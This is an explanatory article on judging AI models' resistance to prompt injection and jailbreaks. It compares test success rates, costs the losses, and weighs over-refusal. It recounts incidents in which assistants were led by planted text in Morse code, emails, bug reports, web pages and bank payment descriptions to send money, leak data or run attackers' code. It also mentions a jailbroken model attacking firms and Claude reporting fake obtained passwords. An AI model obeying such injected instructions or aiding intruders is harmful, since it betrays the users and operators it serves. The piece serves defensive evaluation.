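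Probes gave Opus 4.8 little protection on the desktop, whereas auto mode stopped almost all attacks in the browser. This is probably because auto mode also blocks dangerous actions, so an attack the probes miss can still fail when the assistant tries to act on it. But the tests used different attackers and scenarios, so we can't tell from them how much each layer contributes.

Turning on extended reasoning lowered the share of attack attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in the coding test, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser test. A developer who turned it on everywhere because it helped in coding would have made the browser assistant easier to hijack.

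A larger model can be easier to take over than a smaller one. Without safeguards, 29.7% of browser attacks succeeded against Mythos 5, compared with 0.93% against the smaller Sonnet 5.

### Has anyone solved injection in the browser?

The Decoder reported the zero in the last row of the table under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article contrasts the result with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre said the same that month.

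*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, makes a more modest claim in its title. That claim is right, since attackers hijacked Opus 5 far less often than Opus 4.8, even without safeguards.

The score of zero is due more to the safeguards in auto mode than to Opus 5, since with auto mode on, Mythos 5 also scored zero and Opus 4.8 let through only one attack.

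The result is still impressive, because the complete product stopped every attack in test environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. An operator can reasonably conclude that attacks like these will rarely work on that product.

Even on the most favourable reading, finding no failures in 129 environments is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2.3%. A busy assistant may read thousands of emails and pages a day, so even a much lower rate could matter if attackers planted text in many of them.

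An attack success rate also doesn't measure whether the assistant completed the user's task, so a filter that discarded every email would have a rate of zero. Help Net Security describes a test of PromptGuard, a filter that discards any document it flags, including any information the assistant needed from it. Under one attack on a small model, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than a rival defence, but the assistant finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time.

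The main weakness of a zero success rate in testing is that attackers can invent something the testers didn't try, and this happened to auto mode within weeks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, began using auto mode by default in mid-August 2026. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Anthropic had commissioned an outside firm to test auto mode, and that none of the firm's attacks worked in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed his own attack, which succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small number of trials.

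Zero failures in 72 scenarios gives an upper limit of about 4%, by the same calculation that gives 2.3% for 129. Rehberger's rate doesn't contradict that limit, because it applies only to situations like the ones tested, and he built a new one. His web page presented a series of ordinary obstacles, and the assistant ran the attacker's code while trying to get around them. The page contained no instruction to do anything harmful, so a probe that searches for planted instructions has little to detect.

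## Which measures are meaningful for a deployed assistant?

Rehberger's attack worked on a product that had just passed a professional test with no failures, so an operator needs more evidence than a good score. Attacks on assistants in real use are a useful source because they come with some record of what people lost and why.

### A one-dollar car and a $200,000 wallet

In December 2023, a visitor to a Californian car dealer's website told its chatbot to agree with anything a customer said, then got it to accept one dollar for a new SUV. A tester could have found this weakness within minutes. But the chatbot had no authority to sell cars, so the dealer kept the SUV. The dealer also took the chatbot offline.

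Grok, xAI's chatbot, had access to money through Bankr, a service that creates a cryptocurrency wallet for every account on the social network X that interacts with it. In early May 2026, an attacker posted a message in Morse code and Grok decoded it in a public reply. Bankr's bot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the attacker tokens worth about $200,000. Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* reports that the attacker had first sent Grok's wallet a membership token that unlocked such transfers. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* reports that the token was already in the wallet, and that 80% of the money was returned.

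According to The Insider, an earlier version of Bankr's bot ignored Grok's replies to prevent prompt injection, but the developers didn't carry the protection over to the new version. Rerunning old attacks on each new version would have shown that the protection was missing.

Bankr then barred commands from Grok's replies again, but on 20 May it lost at least $170,000 more from 14 wallets. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) attributes this loss to the same trust between the two bots. That explanation is weakly supported, because the security expert it cites was quoting Bankr's own bot. Bankr promised to repay its users in full.

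### Twenty thousand Instagram accounts

The real case closest to the refund desk is Meta's AI support tool for people locked out of Instagram. Attackers asked it to send a password-reset link for someone else's account to an email address of their own, and it did.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says that the tool worked as intended but that separate code, because of a bug, failed to check that the address belonged to the account. The filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected by a breach that began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May. Meta describes its count for Nebraska as an upper bound, because some of the resets may have been genuine.

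The stolen accounts included one from the Obama White House, according to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*. Thieves also resold short usernames, two of which were reportedly worth more than $1 million together. The Decoder says the attackers bypassed two-factor authentication, a second login check such as a code sent to a phone, but Meta says they could log in only where the owner hadn't turned it on. Meta has the login records but also a reason to play down the damage.

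A jailbreak or prompt-injection test would probably have missed this flaw. The tool was meant to help people reset passwords, and the attackers' request contained no forbidden topic or planted instruction, only a false claim about who was asking. An ordinary software tester would have found the flaw straight away by requesting a reset with the wrong address. According to Meta, a web form using the same code would have sent the same links.

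### A warning that nobody answered

Cline is an AI programming assistant whose developers work in public on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In December 2025 they set up an AI model to sort incoming bug reports and let it run commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, including one with planted instructions.

The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed this and told Cline on 1 January. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) admits that nobody dealt with his report until he published it on 9 February. The company then removed the vulnerable system within 30 minutes. It also began replacing the credentials that an attacker might have stolen, but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February, someone used the still-active credential to publish an altered version of Cline, which stayed up for about eight hours.

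The altered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, without users' consent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The harm was small because the attacker chose to do little. Khan writes in *Clinejection* that the flaw could have let an attacker send malware to millions of developers.

A test did predict this incident, 47 days before it happened. The failure was in how Cline handled the warning.

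### Flaws that researchers found first

Many of the best-known prompt injections are test results with no known victims. EchoLeak, made public in June 2025, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's email and files. An attacker could email an employee, and when Copilot later read the mailbox, it could send company files to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. Hive Security, a security blog, gives the flaw's official severity score as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

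To make EchoLeak work, the researchers had to get past a filter for planted instructions and then find a way to get the data out. Testing the model alone against a fixed list of known attacks would probably have missed it. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes a similar flaw in an email assistant, which could leak the contents of dozens of private messages. Testing the model alone can't reveal this kind of flaw, because the data got out through a security rule in the product that allowed it to load images from a Google address that could also store information.

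Copilot had another such flaw in 2026. According to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), the security company Varonis found that a specially made link could get Copilot to leak a user's data, and Microsoft patched the flaw in August.

### When the attacker is the user

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The attackers told the model they worked for a security company doing defensive tests, and they divided the operation into tasks that looked harmless individually.

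Tests that send a model one openly harmful request at a time would not have predicted this, because few of the attackers' requests looked harmful. A more realistic test would give the model a long project and a false but plausible reason for it. Monitoring across conversations mattered more here, because it let Anthropic discover the campaign and ban the accounts.

A year later, a simpler jailbreak was enough. Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni* reports that Malbear Labs, a nonprofit that studies malicious software, found a jailbroken DeepSeek model attacking a European telecoms provider and 13 affiliated firms. The model gained access to millions of patient records and never refused a request in more than 70 sessions over two weeks. This was predictable from published jailbreak tests, in which FAR.AI has jailbroken every leading downloadable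 model within hours.

The 14 companies could not have protected themselves by choosing a better assistant, because the assistant that was fooled belonged to the attacker. Jailbreak resistance of this kind matters more to developers and governments than to a shop.

### From a success rate to an expected loss

An operator who wants to know what deception will cost needs three numbers:

expected loss per day = attempts per day × success rate × average damage per success

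If *n* attempts each have a probability *p* of success, the expected number of successes is *n* × *p*. Multiplying that by the average damage per success gives the expected loss. The attempts needn't be independent, but the success rate must be an average over the attempts this operator receives, which may be very different from those in a published test.

In an invented example, one refund desk gets 100 fraudulent claims a day and pays 0.2% of them, while another gets four a day and pays 5%.

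| Refund desk (invented figures) | Attempts per day | Success rate | Successes per day | Loss per day at $60 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy public website | 100 | 0.2% | 0.2 | $12 |
| Small members' club | 4 | 5% | 0.2 | $12 |

Both desks pay one fraudulent claim every five days on average, although the first assistant is 25 times harder to fool. If the attempts are independent, each desk has about a 75% chance of at least one loss in any week. If the club's assistant could pay out $3,000 at a time and the thieves knew it, its expected loss would rise to $600 a day, though it would be no easier to fool.

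Attackers can deliberately keep the damage per success low. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes live websites with hidden text telling visiting AI agents to pay a small fee. Zscaler, the security company that found the sites, suspects that the attackers asked for only $1 to $5 to stay within the spending limits that people give their agents. In Zscaler's own test, four of 26 models paid. The attackers' wallet had received some payments, but none matched the requested amount, so there is no evidence yet that an agent in real use was fooled. A limit on each payment would do little if an agent could make hundreds of payments, so the operator should also cap the daily total.

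The formula is less useful when an attacker finds something that works and repeats it. The success rate then jumps to nearly 100%, and the loss depends on how long the operator takes to notice. In another invented example, thieves find one working story a month and use it 20 times a day, taking $60 each time. The shop loses $12,000 if it takes ten days to notice, but $1,200 if it takes one day. Making the assistant twice as hard to fool, so that thieves find a working story every two months, would only halve the average loss.

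The Instagram case fits this pattern. The attack worked for 44 days and took over at most about 460 accounts a day on average. At that rate, discovery within a week would have limited the damage to about 3,200 accounts. Many of the takeovers probably happened near the end, in which case early discovery would have saved even more.

Operators seldom know how many fraud attempts they receive, because an undetected fraud looks like an ordinary refund. They can estimate the number by investigating a random sample of paid claims. Averages are also a poor guide to rare disasters. The Cline incident did almost no harm, but an attacker could have used the same access against a huge number of people, so operators need to consider the worst case separately.

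### Matching the measures to software and staff

Each measure of an assistant has a rough counterpart for conventional software and for human staff. The table helps an operator ask equivalent questions about all three, but the units differ, so the numbers can't be compared directly.

| Measure for an assistant | Counterpart for software | Counterpart for staff |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of a single attempt | Share of known attacks that get through | Click rate per fake phishing email |
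| Success within k adaptive attempts on the whole product | Result of a penetration test, in which hired attackers try to break in | Share of staff who fail at least once in a series of tests |
| Cost or time to a universal jailbreak | Bug-bounty price | Cost of bribing an employee or winning her trust, which nobody publishes |
| Capability left after a jailbreak | Whether an attack takes control of a program or only crashes it | No close match, since a deceived clerk keeps her skills |
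| Detection and repair time | Time to patch | Report rate and time to the first report |
| Damage possible under the permissions granted | Access rights of the program's account | Spending limits and second signatures |
| Over-refusal | Valid orders that the software rejects | Honest customers whom staff turn away |

### One attempt or many

The single-attempt rate suits attacks that reach an assistant once, such as text on a public page it visits. It is also the closest published figure to the success rate in the formula. However, it depends heavily on which attacks are tested. In July 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a perfect score of 1.000 against known injections in connectors, which link the model to services such as email. Against stronger attacks on its search and function-calling tools, the model scored 0.910, so about 9% of the attacks succeeded.

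The same model's score can also change after release. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on OpenAI's connector test in April 2026. It scored 1.000 in the July results. OpenAI says it retests earlier models in their latest versions, so either the model or the test had changed. A shop that bought the April version because of its score might have been running a different version by July.

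The rate of success within k adaptive attempts on the whole product is a better guide to the risk from a thief who keeps trying. The shop should choose k to match its own limits. If it blocks a customer after five refused claims, success within five attempts matters more than success within 200, unless the thief can easily open new accounts. The measured rate can be too high because testers tend to know more than a thief, or too low because they may miss the trick he uses.

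"The whole product" must mean the product the shop will run, with only the safeguards that come with it. VentureBeat advises buyers to have the vendor confirm in writing which success rate applies to their set-up, and to set a pass mark and then test the finished assistant against it before launch.

### The price of a jailbreak and what it buys

Developers can use the cost or time needed to find a universal jailbreak to estimate how much work a dangerous user would have to do. The hundredfold gap FAR.AI found between models and the hours the UK AI Security Institute needed are both useful for this. They are of little use to a refund desk, because a thief wants one payment and has no use for a jailbreak that works across all of chemistry. This measure matters to operators whose assistants could give dangerous help, such as chemistry tutors or security tools.

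The closest software measure to FAR.AI's estimate of an attacker's costs is a bug bounty, the reward a company pays to people who report flaws. A large unclaimed reward suggests that flaws are hard to find, provided that skilled people have looked. But the company chooses the size of the reward, whereas FAR.AI estimates the attacker's costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the AI models they buy to meet a minimum standard of safeguards.

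How capable a model remains after a jailbreak matters when the harm takes skill, as in the cybersecurity tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved almost as often with a jailbreak as without one. The measure is almost irrelevant for a refund desk, because sending money to the wrong card takes little skill. Even a fully capable model can give an attacker false results. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic found that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

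### How long an attack goes on

Detection and repair time deserves more attention than it gets in model tests. It covers several delays, and a good average can hide a long one. Cline took 39 days to act on Khan's report, 30 minutes to remove the vulnerable system once he had published, and eight hours to replace the altered version. Meta says that it disabled its support tool on the day it discovered the attacks, but they had already been going on for more than six weeks. Meta would score very well if an operator counted only the time from discovery to repair, because that measure leaves out those weeks. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a report that people on Telegram, a messaging service, had been discussing the weakness since March.

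Attacks that nobody detects don't appear in these averages, so a company that looks less carefully can report better times. One remedy is to plant harmless test frauds in live traffic without telling the people who monitor it, then record how many they catch and how quickly. Employers already do something similar with fake phishing emails.

Fixing a software flaw has a clear end point, the patch, which took a median of 43 days in Verizon's 2026 study. With an assistant, blocking one wording of an attack may leave many others open, so it matters whether a repair also stops variations. Turning the tool off, as Meta did, stops all of them. Among staff, the first report of a phishing email can arrive within five minutes, and an assistant that can alert a person might match that. Nobody seems to publish how often assistants report attacks, although this would be easy to measure in the same tests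 that count successful attacks.

### What a fully deceived assistant could do

An operator can also assume that the model does whatever an attacker wants, and work out what harm the code around it would fail to prevent. This doesn't require an attack success rate, and the answer doesn't get worse when attackers improve. The answer was an embarrassing conversation for the car dealer's chatbot and a transfer worth $200,000 for Grok's wallet.

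However, a list of permissions can understate what an assistant can affect. The model that sorted Cline's bug reports could read the company's code but not change it. But it shared temporary storage with the system that publishes new versions of Cline, and an attacker could use that storage to reach the publishing credentials. An operator therefore has to trace the assistant's indirect effects as well as its permissions.

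An assistant that can't spend money may still help a thief. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) tested an assistant at Bunq, a bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent €0.02 to a customer's account with instructions planted in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant could deliver a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app, where the customer would have had good reason to trust it. A list of the assistant's tools wouldn't reveal that kind of damage. Vissers and Van hamme's company sells this type of security work, and they found the flaw before any known attacker did.

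This calculation should include only limits enforced by ordinary code, as in designs such as CaMeL. A model's habit of asking for approval doesn't count, because an attacker may persuade the model not to ask. The habit isn't perfect even without an attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 on OpenAI's test of asking users to confirm financial transactions, while GPT-5.5 had scored 1.00.

### The cost of refusing honest people

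Over-refusal belongs in the same calculation as fraud, since an operator pays for both:

total cost = loss from successful attacks + (honest requests × share wrongly refused × cost of each wrong refusal)

Suppose the busy refund desk also handles 2,000 honest requests a day, and the shop is considering a stricter filter. The filter would stop all the fraud, saving $12 a day, but would refuse an extra 1% of honest customers. If each of those 20 people then phones the shop, and a call costs $5 to handle, the filter costs $100 a day. The figures are invented, but when attacks are rare and each causes only a small loss, cutting their success rate to zero can cost more than it saves.

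The balance is different when one successful attack could be catastrophic. OpenAI tests how its models handle three kinds of biology request: harmless ones, "dual-use" ones that could be for research or misuse, and severe ones that could contribute to a weapon. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Biology requests, model without filters | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: not wrongly refused | 0.696 | 0.917 | 0.989 |
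| Dual-use: no unsafe answer | 0.955 | 0.926 | 0.911 |
| Severe: no unsafe answer | 0.961 | 0.958 | 0.943 |

From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, wrong refusals fell from 8.3% to 1.1% of harmless requests, while unsafe answers rose from 4.2% to 5.7% of severely harmful requests. Given 1,000 requests of each kind, GPT-5.6 Sol would answer 72 more harmless requests and give 15 more unsafe answers. That is a net benefit only if an unsafe answer does less than about five times the harm of a wrong refusal, which is hard to believe when the request is for help with a biological weapon.

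But harmless requests are far more common than severe ones. At a hypothetical 10,000 harmless requests for every severe one, the break-even point would rise from about five to about 48,000. People can reasonably disagree about whether an unsafe answer is worse than that. It depends on how much a single reply would help someone build a weapon, which the refusal scores don't measure.

The trade-off also isn't fixed, because better training can sometimes reduce wrong refusals with little loss of safety. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the score on harmless requests rose by 22 points, while the score on severe requests fell by only 0.3 and the dual-use score fell by about three. OpenAI calls the later change a "slight safety regression", and a difference of 1.5 points could be partly chance.

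These scores also measure the model alone, without the filters that screen its requests and answers. OpenAI trains the filters separately so that they are less likely to fail on the same requests as the model. If the two failed independently, a monitor that caught 94.8% of dangerous cases would reduce the rate of unsafe answers from 5.7% to about 0.3%. The real rate could be higher, because the 94.8% comes from a different set of cases and the model and monitor may share weaknesses. The filters also refuse some harmless requests, so honest biologists may be refused more often than the model's 1.1%.

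An operator can measure over-refusal on its own customers before an upgrade. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and counted how many replies broke its rules. When it checked the method on GPT-5.5, the estimates were typically within a factor of about 1.2 of the real rates. A shop could replay last month's genuine claims in the same way and count how many the new version refuses. Also replaying old frauds would show whether the new version had lost a protection, as happened at Bankr, but it wouldn't test the assistant against tricks that thieves haven't tried yet.

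### What to ask a vendor

- Which model version and which safeguards does each attack success rate describe, and will our assistant have the same ones?
- How many attempts did the attackers get at each goal, could they adapt to the complete product, and did anyone outside your company take part?
- With every filter on, what share of honest requests like ours does the assistant refuse?
- If an attacker fully controlled the model, what could it read, send or spend, and which limits does ordinary code enforce?
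- In your last real incident, how long did the attack run before you noticed it, and how long did the repair take?
- Who reads reports from outside security researchers, and how soon do they reply?
- Will you tell us before you change the model or its filters, so that we can repeat our own tests?
- If one of our customers attacks the assistant, can you block that person without suspending our whole account? OpenAI, for example, lets businesses attach an identifier to each user's requests for this purpose.
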